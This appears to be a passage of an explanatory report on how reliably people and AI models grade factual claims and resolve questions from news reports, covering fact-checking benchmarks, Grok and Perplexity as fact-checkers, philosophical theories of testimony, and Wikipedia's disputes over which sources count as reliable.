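The first two figures are minimums, because no person reviewed the errors that all four models repeated. Seo and colleagues had already discarded about 42% of their candidate examples, mostly statements that nobody could check as written, such as one beginning with an unexplained "this". The final counts imply that most of the wrong labels had marked supported statements as unsupported.

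The debatable cases often depend on what a reader knows. One example used "United" and "Red Devils" for the football club Manchester United. The model treated the two names as equivalent, but an annotator who doesn't follow football might not. Other cases depended on whether 1000.3 supports "1000".

Cleaning up the labels changed the ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, dropped from second place to fifth. The leader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rose from 76.0 to 86.0 on a 100-point measure that gives both labels equal weight. Part of that gain comes from the cleanup method, since people reviewed only labels that at least one model had disputed.

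Even experts can do badly on hard material. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields and hid some claims with known answers among them. The experts got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. About four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, mostly because the researchers had planted an error, so the experts missed many errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds in which they reviewed an AI system's verdict and argument. By one count, a correct argument led the expert to fix their answer on 22.4% of the hidden claims, and a wrong one misled the expert on 2.8%.

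News claims are not much easier to grade. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models answer political questions, experienced fact-checkers marked claims as true or false. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim, such as how many governments must criticise the UN Security Council for it to be true that "most states" do.

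The automated grader in NewsBench, which runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, agreed moderately well with the final expert labels but rejected too many claims. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the grader had marked false but the experts had marked true. In 60% of them, the grader's verdict was right or reasonable. For example, the grader rejected a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

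Small error rates add up when a text contains many claims. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 4% of true claims, independently of one another, and an answer makes 17 claims, all true. The chance that at least one gets rejected is

1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50

so half of all flawless answers would fail. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 17 claims per answer in NewsBench, and 41% of its answers contained at least one claim that the grader called false. For ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.5, the figure was 9%. ChatGPT's answers were somewhat shorter, but GPT-5.5 was also part of the grader, and a model may be slow to notice mistakes that it would make itself.

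### Supported by a source, and true

In many of these tests, the grader judges only whether a source supports a statement, and a supported statement can still be false. For example, the Daily Planet DC article wrongly reported that Trump signed the bill on a Tuesday. A grader that read only that article would be correct to label the Tuesday claim "supported", but a reader who took the label to mean "true" would be misled.

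A true claim can also lack any available source, and graders treat such claims differently. NewsBench told its fact-checkers to answer "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted a claim and "true" otherwise, even in ambiguous cases. SAFE and similar systems often answer "unsupported" when they find nothing, so an accurate but obscure claim could pass under NewsBench's rule and fail under theirs.

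Partly true claims are hard to grade because a grader can stop after finding only the supporting evidence. Akhtar and colleagues' example of cherry-picking is a November 2020 claim by US congressman Morgan Griffith that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, which supports Griffith, but an estimate for 2018 showed a rise of 3.4%. Whether omitting that rise makes the claim misleading or only incomplete is a judgment call, and a grader that looked up only the first two figures would not know to make it.

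PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, handles partial truth with six ratings from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models predicted these ratings for more than 6,000 claims. Standard models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect, and web search helped only moderately. These models are now old, and the scoring gave no partial credit, so "mostly true" counted as wrong if PolitiFact chose "half true". In an earlier study that reduced the ratings to true and false, even GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate.

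Scores reached 0.90 when DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the result mostly shows that a model can find an existing fact-check and repeat its conclusion.

Claims are also hard to grade because their truth can change over time. "OPM's page says the government is shut down" was true on the afternoon of November 12 and false a day or so later. NewsBench therefore gives its grader the date each answer was written. Research changes more slowly, but Huang and colleagues warn that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or chosen selectively, and their system searches the wider literature instead of only the cited source.

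### Grok and other assistants as fact-checkers

On X, people who doubt a post often tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, and ask whether it's true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. They also compared the bots' ratings of a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers use directly did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers.

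A later version of the study used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). This is weak evidence that Grok is accurate. When professionals disagree this often, a mismatch between Grok and a fact-checker may mean that Grok was wrong, the fact-checker was wrong, or the post had no clear answer.

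The two bots gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. They contradicted each other outright, with one rating a post true and the other rating it false, on 13.6%. Wack and Warren, who collected 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026, found a similar pattern. In a sample of posts that Grok had rated true or false, a Perplexity model agreed with more than 79% of each kind of verdict. Much of the disagreement seems to be about claims rated mixed. Of 167 claims that Grok had rated mixed and Perplexity could resolve, Perplexity rated 100 accurate.

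Readers often can't check these answers. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Some tests use claims known to be false. NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false news claims for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Because all the claims were false, a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. The British charity Full Fact also found chatbots repeating misinformation, though Grok and a Gemini model got some claims right by citing Full Fact's articles once these were online. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its models through a developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT.

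### Why people use them anyway

The best argument for using Grok to check claims is its coverage. On X, users can also write short corrections called Community Notes, which appear under a post once raters with differing views find them helpful. Of the 29,294 questioned posts that Wack and Warren analysed, 3.3% displayed a note. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a note, usually within seconds.

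X also does not display notes that call a post accurate, so notes can't reassure readers who doubt one. Professional fact-checkers seldom publish such verdicts either, and only 11% of PolitiFact's are "True" or "Mostly True". By contrast, 51.4% of Grok's true-or-false verdicts on questioned posts were "true". If those verdicts are even roughly right, many people are doubting accurate posts, and an assistant may be their only source of confirmation.

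Models can write decent corrections too. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a model write 1,614 Community Notes over three months. Raters on the left, right and centre found them more helpful on average than human-written notes on the same posts. A helpful note isn't necessarily accurate, but raters also credited the model's notes more often with neutral language and good sources.

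Checking claims with a language model costs little. DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut that to $0.21 but lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. Building the benchmark took experts more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim including repeat reviews.

When Pavlíček and colleagues sent their model the same 293 requests a second time, with settings meant to remove randomness, 20 verdicts changed. The 93% that stayed the same is still higher than the rate at which two fact-checkers agree, which is about 60% of posts, but most of the 293 claims were simpler than a typical post on X.

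## When does a report justify believing that an event occurred?

A claim grader can correctly label a statement "supported" because an article contains it, even though the article is wrong. Inferring that an event happened because a source reports it requires some view about when reports deserve belief. Philosophers discuss this under the heading of testimony, which includes both a witness's statement in court and a friend's remark that a shop is open. Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree people learn a great deal from testimony, and that they disagree mainly about how and when.

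Whether a belief is justified is different from whether it is true. For example, a resolver that reads a clear announcement from a usually careful agency can be justified in answering Yes even if the agency was mistaken.

### Must a source earn trust?

David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), argued that people trust reports only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. If people had no inclination to tell the truth and felt no shame when caught in a lie, nobody would have a reason to believe them. Trust in a report should therefore depend on how often reports of that kind have been true. Hume's example of an unreliable kind is gossip about marriages. When two young people of similar standing in a country town meet twice, the neighbours say they are engaged. People enjoy spreading such news, so a sensible person waits for better evidence.

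The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the best-known objection to Hume's standard, which comes from the philosopher C. A. J. Coady. To learn whether people generally tell the truth, I would have to compare what they say with the facts, but I know most of those facts from other people. If I asked Bill to confirm what Alice told me, I would then need somebody to vouch for Bill. Nobody has time to check much history or medicine in person, so Hume's standard seems to leave us with hardly any justified beliefs about either.

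Hume's defenders can reply that a hearer needs evidence only about how reliable this speaker is on this subject, not about testimony in general. The hearer can often get that evidence first-hand, for example by visiting a friend who reports getting a new puppy.

The circularity that worried Coady also affects tests that score resolvers against an exchange's settlements, because the exchange relied on published reports too. A tester can avoid this on some questions by watching the match or recording the price directly, but not on questions about what ministers agreed in private.

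Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. On this view, we may believe a report unless we have a reason to doubt it, much as we believe our eyes unless the light is bad. Coady defends a modern version.

Critics reply that this makes people gullible. The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker gives the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the writer's friends. The reader has no evidence against the story, but believing it seems irrational because the reader also has no idea whether aliens keep truthful diaries.

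Some defenders of default trust therefore add that the hearer must watch for reasons to doubt. This helps with the blogger, since an alert reader knows what an unreliable blog looks like, but less with the notebook, because nobody knows what the warning signs would be. Łukasiewicz, who reviews the debate, concludes that testimony can justify belief, but that it is hard to maintain that it does so without any inference by the hearer.

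### What the hearer and the speaker contribute

Fricker argues that an adult hearer must monitor each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, and needs some reason to think the speaker is reliable on the topic. She exempts young children, who have not lived long enough to have such reasons.

One objection to Fricker's standard is that it is too demanding. A traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Fricker's defenders can reply by pointing to context, since a passer-by has little to gain from lying about a hotel. A more damaging objection is that people are bad at detecting lies, as several studies in social psychology suggest. If justified belief in a report depends on that skill, people have far fewer justified beliefs than they suppose. Other researchers dispute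 these findings, and the question remains open.

Lackey places requirements on both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs enough reason to make relying on the speaker sensible, but this reason can be weaker than Fricker requires, because the speaker must also in fact be a reliable reporter. Lackey judges reliability by the speaker's statements, whatever the speaker privately believes. In her best-known case, a creationist teacher named Stella rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from the textbook, and her pupils can come to know from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.

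Lackey's view makes justification depend partly on the speaker's reliability, which the hearer can't observe. Suppose two people read equally respectable newspapers, but one of the papers has secretly started inventing stories. Both readers have the same reasons for trust, yet on Lackey's view only one of them has a justified belief. A defender can accept this result and reply that the other reader did nothing wrong, but that careful reading can't make up for an unreliable source.

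### How much should one report change a belief?

None of these views gives a number. Bayes' rule does, and some philosophers have used it to explain how a hearer can have good reason to accept a report:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | event) / P(report | no event)

The prior odds are the odds that the event happened, judged before seeing the report. The fraction is the chance of getting this report if the event happened, divided by the chance of getting it if the event did not happen.

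Take an event with a prior probability of 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose a news site would report it 90% of the time if it happened, and would wrongly report it 1% of the time if it did not. The fraction is 0.9/0.01 = 90, so

posterior odds = (1/99) × 90 = 90/99 ≈ 0.91

which is a probability of 90/189, or about 48%. Counting cases makes this less surprising. Among 10,000 such questions, the event happens in 100 and the site reports 90 of those. It does not happen in the other 9,900, but the site reports it in 99 of them. Slightly more than half of the reports are false, even though the site makes a false report on only one non-event in a hundred.

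Hume reached a similar rule without the arithmetic. He would believe a report of a miracle only if the report being false would be an even greater miracle than the event. In the example, there are 99 false reports and 90 true ones, so a report is slightly more likely to be false than true. If the event had had a 50% probability beforehand, the same report would have raised it to about 99%.

How much a report raises the probability of an event depends mostly on the false-report rate. For a report to raise a prior of 1% to 95%, the site could falsely report only about one in 2,100 non-events. Gossip is weak evidence. If villagers report an engagement 90% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there isn't, the fraction is only 3, and their report raises a prior of 1% to about 3%.

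A report of something unlikely can still be trustworthy. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with 100,000 tickets and gets it wrong 1% of the time. Any particular number had a tiny chance of winning. But the paper was also very unlikely to print that number by mistake, because a mistake could have produced any of the 99,999 wrong numbers. The two small chances cancel out, and the reader should be 99% confident that the printed number won. The same goes for a report that a shutdown ended on a particular date, so long as nobody had a motive to get that date printed.

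A second report raises the odds further only if it does more than repeat the first. Alvin Goldman discusses the same condition for experts who agree.

A resolver also needs a prior probability that the event occurred. A market price is a sensible choice for estimating what happened, but a resolver that relies on it to reach a verdict scores the traders partly against their own opinion.

### What a resolver can do with text alone

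A person who doubts a witness can ask a question and watch the reaction, but a resolver has only the documents. Some accounts of testimony include documents. Coady, for example, counts diaries, maps and road signs as "documentary" testimony, even though their makers may never have had the particular reader in mind.

Hume grows suspicious of testimony when witnesses contradict each other, when they are few or of doubtful character, when they have an interest in what they affirm, and when they hesitate or insist too violently. Only the last of these signs is mainly about the manner of speaking, which is lost when a resolver works from text. The resolver can still look for the others. If psychologists are right that people read a speaker's manner badly, losing it may not matter much. Losing the chance to ask a follow-up question probably matters more. A search can sometimes make up for that,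 but only if somebody has already published the answer.

Another worry is that news reports aren't addressed to the resolver. Some philosophers hold that a speaker who tells you something gives you an assurance, a little like a promise, and that this is part of what justifies your belief. A reporter gives no such assurance to a program that collects articles. Lackey replies with a case in which your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn eavesdrops. Evelyn seems to have just as good a reason to believe it as you do. If that is right, a report supports a resolver's answer just as well as it would if it were addressed to the resolver.

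The views differ when the resolver doesn't know the source. For example, a search might return only one article, from an unfamiliar local site, reporting that the governor signed a bill on Friday, with nothing to contradict it.

| View | What a resolver that followed it would do |
|---|---|
| Hume | Find the record of this site, or of similar sites on similar news, and believe the article only as far as the record allows |
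| Reid and Coady | Accept the article unless there is a reason to doubt it |
| Fricker | Look for signs of carelessness or a motive to mislead, and for some reason to think the site reliable on state politics |
| Lackey | Find enough reason to make reliance sensible, knowing that the verdict is justified only if the site really is reliable |

Default trust looks risky for web search because Reid based it on the honesty of human speakers, and many pages now have no human speaker in the usual sense. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that a person who asserts something in public puts their reputation at stake, while generated text puts no one's reputation at stake unless a person or publisher vouches for it. But a resolver that strictly followed Hume would have to abstain whenever it met a new source, and new sources may be the only ones available for local events.

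Fricker's monitoring is perhaps the most practical of the four for a program. It would have caught the article that gave the wrong weekday for Trump's signing of the funding bill. Lackey's view is more useful for explaining afterwards why a verdict was wrong. It distinguishes a resolver that relied on a page no sensible reader would trust from one that sensibly relied on a page that happened to be false. Better reading would fix the first mistake but might not help with the second.

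A question writer can decide in advance which source to trust by naming one agency's page in the resolution criteria. The resolver then only has to find the page and read it. If the criteria refer to "credible reporting" instead, the resolver has to decide which sources are credible.

### Is the model's own verdict testimony?

A reader who sees a model's verdict "Yes, the bill became law" is in the position of the hearer, and the model takes the speaker's place. Philosophers disagree about what the reader has received.

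Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that the usual theories of testimony exclude machines for three reasons. They require that a testifier intend to testify, that we can hold the testifier responsible for the truth of the statement, and that we can trust the testifier in the sense that they could betray us, not merely let us down. Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony" for similar reasons, though she accepts that passengers can reasonably believe them.

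Freiman doesn't think a chatbot's output is an instrument reading either, because theories of instruments deal with signs such as a fuel gauge, whereas chatbots produce sentences. Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output has to state something or let the hearer infer it, an AI has to generate it without direct human involvement, and receiving it has to feel much like hearing from a person.

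That last condition fits resolvers badly. A verdict with a page of fluent explanation would probably meet it, but a bare "No" sent to a payment program would not, even though both would trigger the same payment. Under Freiman's definition, the user also has knowledge if these conditions hold and the statement is true. Taken literally, the definition would count a lucky guess by a poor model as knowledge, so it should also require the system to be reliable.

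Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, come closer to the instrument view. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a duty to defend it with reasons. A parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things has no such duty. It works at most as a measuring instrument, and we can infer that something red is nearby because the parrot reliably squawks at red things. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks. A person can observe a system over time, find it reliable and vouch for it, but they argue that its output gives no reason for belief unless someone vouches for it.

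Comparing a resolver to an instrument is useful up to a point. A thermometer responds to the temperature, while a resolver responds to what people have published about an event. If every outlet carried a false story, a resolver that was working correctly would still give the wrong verdict. A resolver with a good record on one kind of question may also be less reliable on another, as Chainlink's results for sports and politics showed.

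Others place machines outside assertion altogether, or at its edge:

- Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models lack these. They still allow that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the outputs.
- Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require that a system's outputs have the function of describing things and that others can sanction the system. Models with extra training for correctness may meet the first requirement, but they fail the second.
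- *Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position and calls chatbots "proto-assertors".

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that inventing categories helps much. Bell suggests reasoning about an AI as if it were a human testifier wherever the two are relevantly similar, without believing that it is one. People can then ask the questions they already ask about human testifiers, such as when to defer to an AI and how to choose between two that disagree.

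Bell seems right that the label matters little when deciding how far to believe a verdict, because Bayes' rule works for a witness, a parrot or a thermometer. Suppose a resolver gives the wrong answer 4% of the time, whether or not the event happened. A Yes then multiplies the odds by 0.96/0.04 = 24. If the reader's prior was 30%, the event is now about 91% likely. If the prior was 1%, it is only about 20% likely, so a Yes would usually be wrong even though the resolver is 96% accurate. Real resolvers may make fewer mistakes on far-fetched events, but readers can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether they do.

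### Who answers for a verdict?

Whether a model's verdict counts as testimony or judgment matters more when the verdict is wrong and somebody wants to complain. Reid distinguished the two by saying that false testimony is a lie, while a wrong judgment is only an error. A model's mistaken verdict looks more like an error, but when a human judge errs, there is at least a person who has to explain the decision.

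Freiman assigns responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system but admits that it is hard to divide because so many of them are involved. A wrong settlement might start with a false article that a search company ranked first, a developer's model misread, and an exchange acted on. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues for examining every step from the prompt to the use of the answer, because people who look only at the model overlook responsibilities elsewhere. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, warns that treating a model as a responsible speaker would let developers, deployers and institutional users avoid responsibility for the harm their systems cause.

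Sparrow and Flenady want a person to vouch for a model's verdict. That person doesn't have to understand how the model works inside, and having repeatedly seen it perform well can be enough. But if someone disputes the verdict, the person who vouched needs a better answer than "the machine said so", which may excuse them but doesn't justify the verdict. Sparrow and Flenady also think it would be unfair to blame an employee for a wrong verdict if the employee has to approve hundreds a day and can't check them.

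Academic publishing has faced the same problem. Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* quotes a journal editor who thinks authors must take responsibility for the assertions in their paper as well as for using an AI tool. An exchange that met this standard would have to defend the particular verdict, not just its choice of a well-tested model.

Butlin and Viebahn describe how an AI can produce a "proxy assertion" on behalf of a person. UMA's deposit is a good example of the sanction that goes with it. If a bot proposes a wrong outcome, whoever put up the deposit loses it. That person therefore has a reason to check the bot's work and is, in a practical sense, the one making the claim.

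Hall's proposal to lock in a model before trading starts could shift responsibility. Traders who accept the model in advance have arguably agreed to live with its mistakes. The exchange would then be responsible for running the right model on the permitted sources, and nobody would have vouched for the truth of the result. That may be acceptable for people who chose to bet, but a claim grader's publisher can't rely on it, because a writer whose true sentence is labeled "false" never agreed to accept the model's mistakes.

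## What do Wikipedia's disputes over sources show about deciding which ones count?

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have argued for some twenty years about which sources are credible, and anyone can read their archived discussions. A resolver can use only some of what they have worked out, because they wrote their rules for an encyclopedia, which can report that sources disagree, while a resolver usually has to pick one answer.

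### Verifiability and truth

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors may add a claim only if a reliable source has already published it, even when they are certain it is true. Anyone may remove an uncited statement, and whoever wants to restore it must find a citation. The policy requires several high-quality sources for surprising claims and cites Hume in support.

Until July 2012, Wikipedia's verifiability policy said, "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth." The Wikipedia essay *Verifiability, not truth* traces the phrase to a discussion in December 2004. "Threshold" meant a minimum, so a published claim could still be left out for other reasons. The essay compares the rule to a court's rules of evidence, since having such rules doesn't mean a court is indifferent to truth.

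In another of the essay's examples, Wikipedia exists before Louis Pasteur disproves spontaneous generation, the theory that living things can arise from non-living matter, and presents the theory as accepted science. If Pasteur tried to correct the article himself, editors would reject his changes until other scientists had checked his work, because volunteers can't distinguish an unpublished breakthrough from a crank theory.

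Many editors disliked the formula. In an October 2011 discussion preserved in Wikipedia's *User:Crazynas/verifiability rfc*, one editor complained that the formula made "published falsehood" acceptable and wanted the policy to require both verifiability and truth. Another essay, Wikipedia's *Verifiability, and truth*, accepts that relying on third parties saves editors from fighting over what each believes, but warns that the third parties may be wrong.

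The blog post *Verifiability and Truth*, from The Wikipedian, defends the formula as practical, because editors can achieve verifiability but would have no agreed way to end an argument if they appealed directly to the truth. This seems right about disputes between editors, but it doesn't help when everyone knows that the available sources are mistaken. After a 30-day discussion, editors moved the formula to a footnote, though the verifiability requirement barely changed.

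A resolver depends on published reports just as a Wikipedia editor does, but the editor can wait. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiable but not false* warns that early news reports around the world can repeat a false claim until more detailed reports correct it. It suggests waiting perhaps three or four years after a court verdict before describing somebody as guilty, a delay few bettors would accept.

### How a source gets its rating

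Editors used to have the same arguments about the same newspapers again and again. In 2018 they began to collect the results in the perennial sources list. A source gets onto it roughly as follows:

1. An editor asks about the source on a public noticeboard, often because of a quarrel over one citation.
2. Other editors post arguments and examples of the source's errors or corrections. If the matter is important, somebody opens a "request for comment", a formal discussion that invites the wider community.
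3. An editor who took no part, or a small panel, reads the discussion and writes a closing judgment. The closer is supposed to weigh the arguments and not just count votes.
4. Editors summarise the result on the list and link to the discussions.

Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 358* records a September 2021 proposal to downgrade The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, from "generally unreliable" to "deprecated". The site was still not on the list of deprecated sources in May 2024.

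| Rating | Consequence for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it for facts | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, CNN |
| No consensus, or additional considerations apply | They decide case by case | *National Review*, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it, above all on living people | The Federalist, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | They may cite it only in special cases, and the software usually warns them | *Daily Mail*, Occupy Democrats, RT |

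Some sources are also on a blacklist, which stops editors from saving links to them. The blacklist is mainly meant to prevent spam, but a blacklisted site may also be unreliable.

Wikipedia's perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, includes only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly. A local newspaper that editors haven't argued about has no rating, but that doesn't mean it is unreliable.

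Many ratings apply only to one subject or period. As of June 2024, editors rated Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science, but not on other topics. The technology site CNET has three ratings for different periods. Editors consider it generally reliable up to October 2020, when Red Ventures bought it. They reached no consensus on its reliability over the next two years, and rate it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing AI-written articles with many factual errors.

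The ratings affect what readers see. Baigutanova and colleagues (2023) found in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* that the median lifespan of a citation to a source fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted that source.

### The *Daily Mail*, 2017

The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid with a very large online readership, was the first source that editors deprecated. An editor proposed the restriction in January 2017, and 58 of the 84 editors who took part supported it, according to *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail as ‘cynical politically motivated attempt’* (Mayhew, 2017). Five administrators closed the discussion in February and found a consensus that the paper was generally unreliable and that editors should generally not cite it, especially where better sources existed.

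Supporters of restricting the *Daily Mail* as a source accused it of poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?* quotes an editor who argued that Wikipedia would lose little even where the paper was right, because other outlets would also report anything that really happened. The editor thought that an event reported only by the *Mail* probably hadn't happened.

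That argument works well for football scores but less well for scoops. The same post gives the example of the *National Enquirer*, another tabloid, which was for a while the only outlet to report, correctly, that the US presidential candidate John Edwards had had an affair and a child. Wikipedia's editors argued about the story until other outlets confirmed it, and they lost only time. A resolver whose deadline fell before that confirmation might have wrongly answered No.

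Opponents replied that a mass-circulation newspaper must be a suitable source for some things, and that the *Mail* may have been more reliable in the past. *The Times* suspected that Wikipedia's editors disliked the *Mail*'s opinions more than its errors. The *Mail* pointed out that it and its website had published more than half a million stories the year before, and that the press regulator had upheld only two complaints of inaccuracy against each.

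The regulator's figure is weak evidence, because a regulator rules only on the complaints it receives. The editors' evidence had the opposite weakness, because a collection of known falsehoods doesn't show how common falsehoods are. Checking a random sample of articles would have been more informative than either.

Will Oremus of *Slate* praised the decision but objected more generally that "bans are binary, whereas journalistic credibility lies on a spectrum" (quoted in TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth, 2017, *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia*). The editors left some room for judgment. According to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources, they can still cite the *Mail* for its own views, and should review old citations one at a time. Editors challenged the decision in 2019, and the community upheld it.

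The restriction applies to the publication an editor cites, so a story can become usable when a better outlet reports it. One editor on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard explained in 2023 that if the BBC reports something, the BBC's endorsement counts even if the *Mail* also published it. This assumes the BBC did some checking of its own.

### The Anti-Defamation League, 2024

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and publishes widely quoted counts of antisemitic incidents. In April 2024, Wikipedia's editors began discussing how far to rely on it. About 120 of them took part over two months. Some defended its reliability on every subject, while others called it "categorically unreliable".

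Critics argued that the ADL had acted as an advocate for Israel and that this had damaged its factual work. They objected that it had changed its methods to count some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents, and that it used a definition of antisemitism they considered too broad. The administrator who assessed that part of the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it.

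The ADL said the decision was part of a "campaign to delegitimize" the group, and more than 40 Jewish organisations also criticised the decision. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, worried about what would happen to American Jews if journalists also began to ignore the ADL's data while antisemitism was rising.

Editors reached three separate judgments about the ADL. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including on whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic. They considered it roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved. They also accepted its hate symbol database as a source for a symbol's existence and simple facts about it, but not for the symbol's history. Stephen Harrison pointed out in *Slate* in 2025 that Wikipedia had not banned the ADL, despite many headlines to the contrary.

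Part of this dispute was about definitions. Two people can agree on what happened at a protest and still disagree about whether it was an antisemitic incident. A source rating can't settle that disagreement, but careful resolution criteria can avoid it. To answer "Will antisemitic incidents increase?", the resolver has to choose between the disputed definitions. "Will the ADL report more than 9,000 incidents for the year?" can be resolved from the ADL's report alone, since even the ADL's critics would accept the report as evidence of what the ADL counted.

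### Philip Roth and his own novel, 2012

Philip Roth's novel *The Human Stain* is about a professor who hides that he comes from a Black family. In 2012, Wikipedia's article on the novel said that the life of the literary critic Anatole Broyard had allegedly inspired it. Roth knew this was wrong and asked for a correction through a representative. An administrator replied that an author might be the greatest authority on his own work, but that Wikipedia required secondary sources.

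Roth then published an open letter to Wikipedia on the website of *The New Yorker*. He explained that the novel was inspired by something that had happened to a friend, the Princeton sociologist Melvin Tumin. Editors could cite the letter, and they added Roth's account to the article.

Roth's complaint clearly has merit, because only he could know what he had in mind when he wrote the book. But an editor who receives a private message can't easily confirm who sent it, and readers can't check it at all. Authors can also misremember, or have reasons to deny that they based a character on a real person. Reviewers had compared the professor with Broyard, so an article could accurately report both the comparison and Roth's rejection of it.

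Wikipedia's verifiability policy allows people's published statements as sources about themselves, provided that nobody can reasonably doubt their authenticity and they make no claims about third parties. Roth's account involved both Broyard and Tumin, so it would have been an awkward fit for this exception. The letter mainly let anyone check that Roth had really given this account, but readers still had to decide whether to believe him.

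A resolver could treat a company or a ministry the same way. Its press release is excellent evidence of what it has announced, but much weaker evidence that a product works or that a ceasefire is holding.

Wikipedia's treatment of Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian of Chicago's Haymarket riot of 1886, is harder to defend. TechYes recounts that editors rejected his corrections to the article as a minority view, although he cited primary sources and had written two books on the subject. Textbooks had repeated the older account for decades, which made it easier to verify. Unlike Roth, who asked people to take his word for something private, Messer-Kruse had evidence that others could inspect. A resolver that counts articles would make the same mistake whenever a correction is newer and less widely repeated than the error.

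### The charge of political bias

Larry Sanger co-founded Wikipedia and has become one of its best-known critics. *The Truth of Wikipedia* (Tkacz, 2012) quotes a memoir that says he had wanted a policy against bias since Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor. In 2025 Sanger published nine proposals for reform, including one to abolish what he calls source blacklists. The Media Research Center, an American conservative group, also attacked Wikipedia's source ratings that year as biased against conservative outlets. Critics can point out that editors rate CNN and MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) generally reliable but have deprecated Breitbart, Newsmax and The Daily Caller.

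Defenders of the list reply that editors rate sources on accuracy, not opinion. Editors have also deprecated Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone on the left, and they rate conservative papers such as *The Daily Telegraph* as generally reliable. The verifiability policy doesn't require sources to be neutral. The Wikipedian, which supported the restriction on the *Mail*, warned in the same post that editors must not apply a political test, even an unofficial one.

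Counting the outlets on each side can't settle the matter, because one side's outlets may publish more falsehoods. Yang and Colavizza controlled for each outlet's factual reliability in *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia* (2024) and still found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the news sources that Wikipedia cites. This gives the critics some support. But the reliability scores came from another rating organisation, whose judgments might also be biased, and the study covered the citations editors chose, which the list only partly determines.

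The editors who rate sources are also a selected group. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) describes how Wikipedia came to firmly oppose pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Editors who were more sympathetic to these, or to conservatism, grew discontented, and many left. Consensus is easier to reach once the people who disagree have gone, so agreement among today's editors is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Judgments about sources also differ between language editions. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, which the English edition largely deprecates.

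### Grokipedia's sources

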